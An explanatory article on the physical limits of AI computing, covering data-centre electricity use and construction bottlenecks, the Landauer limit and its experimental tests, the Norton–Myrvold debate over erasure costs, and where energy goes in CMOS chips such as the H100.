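# Physical limits on AI computing: energy efficiency, atmospheric and geothermal power, and waste heat

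## What sets the amount of computing an AI can have, and how much power does it use now?

Each time a chip multiplies two numbers or moves a result into memory, it uses a little electrical energy, practically all of which turns into heat that must be removed. The amount per operation is tiny, but artificial intelligence (AI) requires enormous numbers of operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, attributes a significant portion of the recent improvement in AI models to growth in computing. In a 2024 analysis, it estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs, which fit a model to its data, was growing about fourfold a year. How long such growth could continue depends on thermodynamics (the science of heat and work), chip engineering, how much power is available on Earth, and how much heat can leave the planet.

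Most of the subject hangs on one identity:

$$\text{operations per second} = \text{power} \times \text{operations per joule}$$

Power is energy per second, so the seconds and joules cancel as they should. The relation holds by definition, and no invention can break it. A second relation comes from the conservation of energy:

$$\text{heat to remove per second} = \text{power supplied}$$

Nearly all the electricity a data centre (a building full of servers) uses turns into heat on site. A tiny share leaves as light in optical fibres and becomes heat elsewhere. A site that draws a gigawatt therefore warms its surroundings about as much as a one-gigawatt heater would. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator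 gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise a further fourfold by 2027.

An operator who wants more computing therefore has to find more power or get more operations from each joule. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese-made AI chips deliver 10 to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to a Taiwanese news report of September 2026, 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. By that estimate, a one-gigawatt site filled with Chinese-made chips would perform 10 to 30% as many operations as one filled with imported chips, and would give off the same amount of heat.

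### Units and concepts

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift a 100-gram apple by one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip the industry uses as a yardstick, has a design power of 700 watts. Electricity statistics mostly come in watt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. People often confuse gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), which describe how fast a site can draw energy, with terawatt-hours, which describe how much it drew over some period. A steady load of 1 GW uses about 8.8 TWh in a year.

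One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The energy it takes depends on the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, but they make the arithmetic less exact. According to Epoch AI, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. A figure for FLOP per joule that omits the precision can easily mislead by a factor of two, and by more for chips that work in 4 bits.

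The IEA estimates that the energy AI uses per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved much more slowly. Epoch AI found that their peak operations per second per watt rose by a factor of about 1.28 a year between 2010 and 2024. The rest of the reduction has to come from other sources, mainly software that does the same task with fewer operations.

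Effective compute is the term for computing power after an adjustment for better software. Suppose a site can perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and a programmer finds a method that reaches the same result with half the operations. The site now has 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, on the same power and with the same heat. So effective compute can keep growing for a while after raw computing has stopped. (It need not lower the electricity bill, either. The IEA notes that video generation, reasoning and tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.)

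Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system are consistent with what can be seen from outside. For *W* equally likely arrangements, it equals *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (kelvins measure temperature from absolute zero). A memory cell that could hold either a 0 or a 1 has two arrangements, so its entropy is *k* ln 2, about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall. Resetting the cell to 0 removes its entropy, so the reset must add at least as much entropy to the surroundings by releasing heat. At room temperature, the minimum heat is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as the Landauer limit.

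The same law restricts engines. An engine that takes in heat at a temperature *T*ₕ and rejects heat at a lower temperature *T*꜀ can turn at most a fraction

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. This is the Carnot limit. Underground water at 200 °C (473 K), with surroundings at 20 °C (293 K), could yield at most 38% of its heat as electricity, and a real plant gets less. The limit tightens as the temperatures approach each other, which is why a vast store of lukewarm heat may be worth rather little as a source of power.

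### Three kinds of bound

The word "limit" has at least three senses in discussions of AI computing, and mixing them up leads to faulty arguments.

Some bounds, such as the Carnot limit and the conservation of energy, are laws of nature that no amount of money or intelligence can overcome. It is still worth checking the conditions under which such limits apply. The Landauer limit, for example, is the minimum energy needed to erase information, so a computer that erased nothing would not have to spend that energy at each step.

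Other limits are specific to a particular design. An H100 needs about a trillionth of a joule for each 16-bit operation because of how its transistors switch and how far its data has to travel along wires. Engineers can improve such a design for some time before reaching its limits, but a different design could still bring large gains.

Industry, money and permission also limit computing. Factories can deliver only so many turbines and transformers, investors will lend only so much, and a county may not allow the building. In practice, these limits are often the first to constrain computing, and they can change within a few years.

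Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, confused different senses of "limit" when he said that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips," in an interview reported in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025). His evidence was that the United States expected to need another 92 GW for AI while building essentially no new nuclear power stations. That may be a fair complaint about construction, but it is not a natural limit. By Epoch AI's count, the United States produced 477 GW of electricity on average in 2023, so 92 GW would be about a fifth more. Epoch thought that developers could arrange a rapid expansion with natural gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, if supply bottlenecks permitted.

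### One gigawatt for one year

The identity is easiest to grasp with numbers in it. Take a data centre with a supply of 1 GW and fill it with H100s. Each chip has a design power of 700 W, but it also needs processors to direct it, a network, cooling and power distribution, and Epoch AI puts the peak demand for the whole lot at 1,700 W per chip. So:

- A gigawatt supports 10⁹ / 1,700 ≈ 590,000 chips.
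- At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, in 16-bit precision, they perform about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, or about 3.7 × 10²⁸ in 8-bit precision.

The whole site then performs 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule at 16 bits. The accelerator chip alone would perform 1.4 × 10¹², so more than half of the site's electricity goes to other things.

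These are peak figures, and real programs do not reach them because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained its large model Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP, so Meta got around 40% of the peak. At the same rate, the gigawatt site would deliver about 7.5 × 10²⁷ useful FLOP a year, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B almost 190 times. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the site would deliver in about a day.

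The H100 is no longer the newest chip, and recent sites get more computing from each watt. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest site in operation, with the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, from September 2026, lists the same site at about 946 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). That is roughly 860 W per H100-equivalent, half of the 1,700 W in the example, so a gigawatt at such a site can run about twice as many operations. The ratio is rough because the two rankings date from slightly different months.

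### How much power data centres use

Data centres, including many that have little to do with AI, used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA attributed 45% of this to the United States, 25% to China and 15% to Europe. It found that data centre consumption had grown by around 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. In 2025, consumption grew by 17% to 485 TWh, and consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

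The IEA's three projections of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 have hardly changed. In April 2025 it expected around 945 TWh. A year later it expected 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand, with AI-focused sites tripling their use. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, with AI-optimised sites accounting for about 75% of the increase. Spending plans grew enormously over the same period. The IEA attributes the mismatch to supply-chain shortages, which have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, and says the prospects for growth after 2030 have if anything improved.

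Converting these totals to average power makes them easier to compare with natural energy flows. A year has about 8,766 hours, so 485 TWh a year is 485,000 GWh / 8,766 h ≈ 55 GW. Humanity uses energy in all forms, including fuel for heating, transport and industry, at a rate of about 20 TW (terawatts, or thousands of gigawatts).

| | Energy per year | Average power | Relative to 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
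| Data centres, 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | 0.24% |
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 0.28% |
| Data centres, 2030 (April 2026 projection) | 950 TWh | 108 GW | 0.54% |
| Data centres, 2030 (*World Energy Outlook 2026*) | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | 0.57% |
| All electricity generated, 2025 | 32,402 TWh | 3,700 GW | 18% |

The last row uses the IEA total in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. The comparison with 20 TW slightly understates data centres' share, because the 20 TW counts fuel before power stations burn it, and power stations lose a good part of the heat. If gas plants that were 50% efficient supplied all of the 55 GW, they would burn fuel at a rate of 110 GW, which is still only about half a percent of what humanity uses.

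By a rough estimate, AI-focused sites account for 20 GW of the 55 GW, a little over a third. The November outlook projects that AI data centres will use an extra 350 TWh a year within four years, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. If that increase amounts to a tripling, as in the April report, these sites used about 175 TWh in 2025, which averages 20 GW. The estimate is only moderately reliable because it combines two IEA publications whose definitions and starting years may differ.

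Epoch AI's count of very large AI data centres provides a rough independent check on the power estimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 such sites were in operation or under construction, with the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP per second at 16 bits if every chip ran at full speed. At Colossus 2's 860 W per H100-equivalent, they would draw 38 GW at full load, and less on average. This is compatible with 20 GW in 2025 and growth of 50% a year, though older chips use more power per H100-equivalent than Colossus 2 does and the count includes some unfinished sites.

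Reports about data centres also quote capacity, which is much higher than consumption. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* counts 120 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Average draw in 2025 was 55 GW, which suggests that data centres use a bit under half of their capacity. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that the figure was 40 to 50%. Operators fill their buildings gradually and keep a margin for peaks. A regional count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in 聯合新聞網, is close to the IEA's total: about 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026, over 24 GW in China, about 15 GW in the rest of Asia, and about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

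Individual sites have grown faster than the industry as a whole. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built "AI factories" by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. Colossus 2 is the largest operating site on Kiplinger's list, followed by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic (818,000 H100-equivalents) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (769,000). OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, which tops the list for 2030, should have 5.1 million, nearly five times as many as Colossus 2 has today.

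The power used by the largest training runs grows more slowly than their computing, which grows by a factor of four a year. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis shows why. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 needed 27 MW. On trend, a leading run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times more than Llama 3.1. But Epoch expected hardware to become four times as efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the operations per joule again, and runs to last three times longer, which spreads the same energy over more days and so requires less power. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves an increase of about 200 times, to 6 GW for a single run. Over the six years from 2024, power would grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, far faster than any electricity grid grows.

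### What holds construction back

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would probably be the first thing to constrain AI training in this decade, and the supply of chips the next. By late 2026 both are short, and neither shortage has much to do with how much energy there is. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, expects the world to add around 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, against 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The 120 GW of new data centres that the agency expects by 2030 is about 1% of that. (Much of the new capacity will be solar, which produces only part of the time, so the fair comparison is a few percent.)

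The difficulty is getting electricity to the site. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, storage and large consumers, are waiting for a grid connection, and the IEA calculates that yearly grid investment has to rise by about half from its present 400 billion dollars to meet demand up to 2030. A data centre takes two or three years to build. A high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, and plans to expand a grid can take 10 to 15 years. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned more data-centre capacity than the peak demand the local grid can support today. The IEA does not expect all of it to be built, and since developers have reason to queue in several places at once, real demand is probably lower than the queues suggest.

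Equipment is also scarce. According to Panorama, power transformers, which step voltage up or down between a line and its users, used to arrive within 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48 months. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the IEA's April report by currentclimatedp, puts the wait at two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Turbine orders jumped 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are wary of building factories for a boom that might pass.

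The turbine shortage matters because many American developers want to avoid the grid and burn gas on their own land. By August 2026 the IEA had found plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to US data centres, almost as much as the gas capacity of the European Union. In April, however, the agency expected only 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to be powering data centres by 2030, and currentclimatedp lists only 5.6 GW under construction out of 70 GW of proposed onsite power of all kinds. Onsite generation is also awkward for AI because a data centre's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A site that has to ride out such swings and its own breakdowns needs 30 to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would suggest.

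Memory is the current bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The IEA expects the memory shortage that developed over the winter of 2025–26 to last at least until the end of 2027. The November outlook lists another bottleneck, advanced packaging, in which manufacturers join processor and memory into one unit. Which shortage limits computing first depends on the country. In China, 聯合新聞網 reports, the main constraint is the supply of chips, and customers have been slow to fill new data centres partly because they cannot get enough chips.

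Money and local opposition also limit how much computing can be built. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt. That comes to 40 to 50 billion dollars for the gigawatt site in the example, five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of the same power. The agency puts total investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030 at 3.9 trillion dollars, more than AI companies can pay out of their own funds, so the pace of building depends on what lenders and shareholders think AI will earn. In Box Elder County, Utah, opposition and lawsuits have held up Stratos, a project that would draw 9 GW if completed, more than the whole state uses now. Its backers say they will start with 1.5 GW.

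## What is the least energy a computation can use?

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy only for operations that discard information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument for this limit in 1961.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A box with a partition down the middle and one gas molecule inside can store a bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left side by a procedure that works whichever side it started on.

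Halving the number of possible states removes the bit's entropy of *k* ln 2, and the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T* they gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, which gives

$$\frac{Q}{T} \ge k \ln 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \ge kT \ln 2$$

At 300 K, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The box also shows where the heat comes from. Pull out the partition, so that the molecule roams the whole volume *V*, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A one-molecule gas has pressure *kT*/*V*, so the piston does work

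$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2$$

The gas stays at the same temperature, so all of this work leaves as heat.

An operator who first checks the molecule's position still has to use this energy eventually, because the check creates a record of the bit that the operator must also erase.

Ordinary logic also discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The limit assumes that the machine reuses its memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine with a free supply of blank memory could record data with as little heat as one likes. But preparing blank memory takes energy, and a fair account includes it.

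### Measuring the limit

The principle went untested for fifty years, partly because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure directly. Physicists eventually got around this by tracking a particle and calculating the heat from its path and the known forces on it. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of the first such test, which a team in Lyon published in 2012.

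Their memory was a silica bead in water, about two thousandths of a millimetre across. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two traps with an energy barrier between them. Such barriers are usually measured in *kT*, which is roughly the energy of thermal jostling. The Landauer limit is 0.693 *kT*. The team dimmed the laser to lower the barrier from over 8 *kT* to about 2.2 *kT*, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the trap that represented 0, and raised the barrier again. They did this a few hundred times at each setting.

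Slower erasures released less heat, approaching a fitted value of 0.72 *kT* for infinitely slow erasure. The heat above that value was proportional to 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the time spent dragging the bead.

One weakness was that the bead never ended up in the right trap more than about 95% of the time, and imperfect erasure has a lower limit. For a success rate *p*, it is

$$Q \ge kT\,[\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

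To get around this, the team averaged only the successful runs, which is an approximation. Their slowest procedure took 40 seconds, succeeded only 80% of the time, and released 0.26 *kT* on average over all runs. That is well below 0.693 *kT* but above the 0.19 *kT* that the formula gives for 80% success.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, managed complete erasure. A camera followed a fluorescent particle, and every 10 milliseconds a computer adjusted the voltages that pushed it, imitating two wells with a 13 *kT* barrier between them. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*. The team also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle ended up on a random side and no information was lost. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*.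 The control makes this the more convincing experiment, since it ties the cost to erasure and not to pushing a particle around. (Some individual erasures took less than the limit because thermal jostling happened to help. The limit applies to the average.)

Physicists have since tested the principle in many other systems. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites experiments on nanomagnetic bits, superconducting circuits and a single atom. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes a test much closer to commercial hardware. The experimenters slowly erased a silicon DRAM cell, which stores a bit as electric charge, using instruments that could detect single electrons. The cell did not reach the Landauer limit even when the erasure was effectively infinitely slow, and its efficiency got worse as they reduced the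 error rate. This doesn't contradict the law, which only sets a minimum, but it suggests that a standard memory cell uses extra energy that slower erasure alone won't eliminate.

### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the usual derivation is wrong, although his own analysis arrives at the same minimum for a random bit. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) objects to the first step, which assigns an entropy of *k* ln 2 to a bit because nobody knows its value. A molecule behind a partition is on one side, whether or not anyone knows which, and it can't move to the other. Norton argues that treating this ignorance as thermodynamic entropy misapplies the entropy formula.

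His alternative starts from the requirement that a single procedure must work on both states and leave the surroundings in the same condition whichever bit was stored. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic arrangements into one, so there must be a separate final arrangement of memory and surroundings for every possible starting arrangement, whether the bit was 0 or 1. That is twice as many as either bit value would require alone, which adds *k* ln 2 of entropy.

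The two accounts differ on predictable bits. If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the usual formula gives a minimum of about 0.33 *kT*, while Norton's minimum is still 0.69 *kT*. He knows of no procedure that reaches the lower figure and meets both of his conditions.

Norton's other objection has larger consequences. Norton (2013), in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, argues that random fluctuations prevent molecular processes from completing unless they create a good deal of entropy. The odds that a process has finished, rather than slipped back to its start, are

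$$\frac{P_\text{finished}}{P_\text{not finished}} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

An entropy increase of *k* ln 2 gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require an increase of *k* ln 20, or about 3*k*, which is more than four times the Landauer figure. Norton argues that every step of a computation requires such an increase, including steps that erase nothing.

Charles Bennett, who worked out much of the theory of computing without erasure at IBM, had already answered earlier critics. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, concedes that the principle is in a sense just a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still explains a lot. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, takes on the fluctuations directly with a proof that neither ignores them nor assumes that perfectly reversible processes exist. If one procedure brings two distinguishable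 states to the same final state, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the entropies it creates in the two cases, then

$$e^{-\delta_1/k} + e^{-\delta_2/k} \le 1$$

If the two entropy increases are equal, each must be at least *k* ln 2. A designer can make one smaller, but only by making the other larger. Cutting *δ*₁ to 0.1*k* forces *δ*₂ up to at least 2.35*k*, so the average rises.

Myrvold also argues that fluctuations don't prevent a process from getting as close to reversible as one likes. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin'…*, jointly state that their results are compatible, despite the apparent contradiction. Myrvold counts the entropy created in the memory and the heat reservoirs but leaves out the machinery that drives the process, which Norton includes. The experiments can't be used to decide between them because they also leave out the machinery. Jun and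 colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded the energy used by their camera, computer and lamp.

So the Landauer limit probably holds as a minimum for erasing a random bit. If Norton is right, the minimum for a whole machine is higher, perhaps much higher when the computation has many steps.

### Reliability and speed

A bit has to keep its value despite random thermal motion. In the Lyon experiment, the bead hopped over the 8 *kT* barrier about once in 3,000 seconds and over the 2.2 *kT* barrier about once in 10 seconds, both too often for a computer.

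In the simplest model, noise flips a bit during an operation with probability e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier. Suppose a chip switches 10²⁵ bits a year, roughly as many as an H100 would if each of its 8-bit operations switched a few hundred. For the chip to average only one error a year, the barrier must be *E* = *kT* ln 10²⁵ ≈ 58 *kT*, about 84 times the Landauer limit. Making errors a thousand times rarer adds only 7 *kT* to the barrier.

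But a high barrier doesn't have to cause a high loss. Jun and colleagues used a barrier of 13 *kT* and lost only 0.71 *kT*, because they lowered and raised it gently. The 58 *kT* minimum applies only to circuits that discard the barrier's full energy each time they switch, so it isn't a law of nature. By the formula for imperfect erasure, tolerating a 1% error rate lowers the minimum energy for erasing a bit by only 8%.

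Speed costs energy as well. The heat from an erasure that takes a time *τ* is roughly

$$Q \approx kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{B}{\tau}\right)$$

where *B* depends on the device. For the bead in Lyon, *B* was about 8 seconds, so a 10-second erasure released about twice the limit, and getting within 10% of it would have taken around two minutes. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, note that *B* is close to the time the memory takes to settle. A memory that settles faster can therefore erase faster for the same heat.

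One way to exploit this is to replace the bead with a tiny mechanical oscillator that meets very little friction. *Information and thermodynamics* (2021) reports that such a device reached the limit, with an uncertainty of 1%, in 100 milliseconds. That is still a hundred million times longer than one cycle of a processor that runs at a billion cycles a second. With so little friction to remove it, energy also stays in the memory for a while and heats it. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) reports that when erasures follow one another quickly, the memory warms up and stays out of equilibrium for a long time, which affects both its reliability and the energy needed for the next erasure.

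### Why colder chips do not lower the limit

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling the chip lowers it. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment with a single-electron device at about 0.1 K, where *kT* ln 2 is 3,000 times smaller than at room temperature.

The trouble is that a refrigerator then has to move the heat from the cold chip to the warm surroundings. The Carnot limit applies to refrigerators as well as engines. Removing heat *Q* from a chip at *T*꜀ and releasing it at *T*ₕ takes at least *Q*(*T*ₕ/*T*꜀ − 1) of work. With *Q* = *kT*꜀ ln 2 for one erasure, the total is

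$$kT_c \ln 2 + kT_c \ln 2\left(\frac{T_h}{T_c} - 1\right) = kT_h \ln 2$$

The chip's temperature cancels out, so with a perfect refrigerator the minimum energy depends only on the temperature of the place where the heat finally goes. Real refrigerators need more work than this. Cooling can still lower a particular chip's energy use, for example by reducing leakage in its transistors, but that saving has to exceed the electricity used for cooling.

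### From bits to operations

Converting a limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, estimates that an 8-bit operation loses 8 bits because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

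That is about the minimum for a multiplier that discards its inputs, and actual multipliers erase many more bits. The textbook circuit for two 8-bit whole numbers uses 64 AND gates to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. It then adds the eight shifted rows that result, using about 56 one-bit adders of about five gates each, for a total of about 344 gates. Each gate overwrites its previous output every time the circuit runs. The count is different for 8-bit floating-point numbers, because the multiplier is smaller but the chip also has to handle exponents and keep a running total in higher precision. A few hundred erasures is still a reasonable guess.

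The last column of the table compares each case with an H100, which performs about 2.9 × 10¹² 8-bit FLOP per joule at its design power.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Energy per erasure | FLOP per joule | Relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Forethought) | *kT* ln 2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 12 million times |
| 100 | *kT* ln 2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 million times |
| 344 (textbook multiplier) | *kT* ln 2 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 350,000 times |
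| 344, discarding the whole barrier | 58 *kT* | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4,200 times |

The first three rows rest on the same law of nature but differ by a factor of 34, so there is no single "Landauer limit in FLOP per joule". The final row is probably the most relevant to a conventional chip, but it still omits the energy for moving data along wires.

### Do AI chips use 50 quintillion times the minimum?

Estimates of how far computers are from the Landauer limit vary widely, mostly because they count different things. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the energy of a single switching event at about 1,000 *kT*. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says modern computers use a billion times the limit. An 8-bit FLOP on an H100 takes 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 120 million times the minimum for one erasure, but each FLOP involves many erasures.

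Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are typically three or four characters long. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports that AI chips use roughly 50 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁹) times the minimum energy per token. It calls the chips "staggeringly wasteful" and treats the gap as room for better hardware.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the theoretical minimum energy per token. Choosing among 100,000 possible tokens produces at most 16.6 bits of information, though English is predictable enough that the real amount is more like 3 to 5 bits. The paper uses 12 bits as a working figure. Erasing 12 bits takes at least 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, while the model actually uses about 1.8 joules per token.

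The arithmetic is right, but the minimum covers only erasing the bits in the answer, not the computation needed to find it. Litowitz and colleagues say that a token takes around 10¹² FLOP, each involving many erasures, and that this accounts for much of the gap. The popular article leaves that out.

The minimum is much higher when it includes the erasures made during the computation. At 10 erasures per FLOP, 10¹² FLOP need at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ joules, and the actual energy use is about 60 million times higher. At 344 erasures per FLOP, the minimum is about 10⁻⁶ joules and the ratio is about 2 million. So roughly 12 of the 20 orders of magnitude in the headline figure come from omitting these erasures rather than from wasteful chips. The paper also estimates that the whole US grid could power about 10³⁸ tokens a year at the Landauer limit. At 10 erasures per FLOP, the same correction reduces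 that to about 5 × 10²⁶.

The 12-bit figure could be the minimum only for a machine that undid all its intermediate work without erasing any of it. For ordinary chips, the 10¹² FLOP per token depends mostly on the software and the size of the model. A program that produced equally good text with a tenth of the operations would use about a tenth of the energy on the same hardware.

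## How close are today's chips to the limit of their design?

An H100 at full speed and full power uses about 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a figure of about 0.15 pJ for the arithmetic alone on modern chips. If that holds for the H100, cutting the energy used for arithmetic to zero would make the chip only about a quarter more efficient. Much of the remaining energy goes into moving numbers around.

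### Where the energy goes

CMOS builds its logic gates from pairs of transistors. One transistor can connect the gate's output to the supply voltage, and the other can connect it to ground. The output wire stores electric charge, and its capacitance *C* is the amount of charge it holds per volt. Raising the wire from zero to a voltage *V* draws a charge *CV* from the supply, which delivers that charge at voltage *V* and so gives up an energy of

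$$CV \times V = CV^2$$

Half of this energy ends up stored in the wire, and the transistor's resistance turns the other half into heat. When the gate later connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too. A better transistor doesn't help, as long as the supply voltage is fixed and the switching is abrupt. (Adiabatic circuits avoid most of the loss by charging the wire gradually.)

Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changes as they get thinner. At the 0.7 volts used in today's chips, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.1 pJ, not much less than a 16-bit operation. Transistors have shrunk and each now needs far less energy, while the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires used about half the switching energy, and they think the share has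 grown since.

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Based on an older leakage figure, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts, nearly three-quarters of the chip's design power. Modern transistors leak much less because their gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon, and a figure for that type gives a total of about 0.01 watts. The true value for a fast, hot chip is probably well above that, because designers usually accept some leakage in exchange for speed. But leakage has not come to dominate energy use as the industry feared in the early 2000s, and a 2014 study put it at under 2% of a processor's energy.

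Moving data off the chip takes the most energy per bit. The figures below, which Ho and colleagues collected from earlier studies, vary with the hardware and the task.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Leakage of one transistor during one switching time | about 0.000001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
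| Moving one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory (DRAM) | about 5 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes about 80 pJ, as much energy as 500 operations. Older figures in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a January 2026 slide deck by Stanford computer architect John Hennessy, show the same pattern. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 pJ, a read from the nearest on-chip cache 10 pJ, a read from the farthest cache 100 pJ, and a read from main memory 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. Handling an instruction takes 20 to 40 pJ on a conventional processor, so AI chips issue one instruction for a large block of multiplications.

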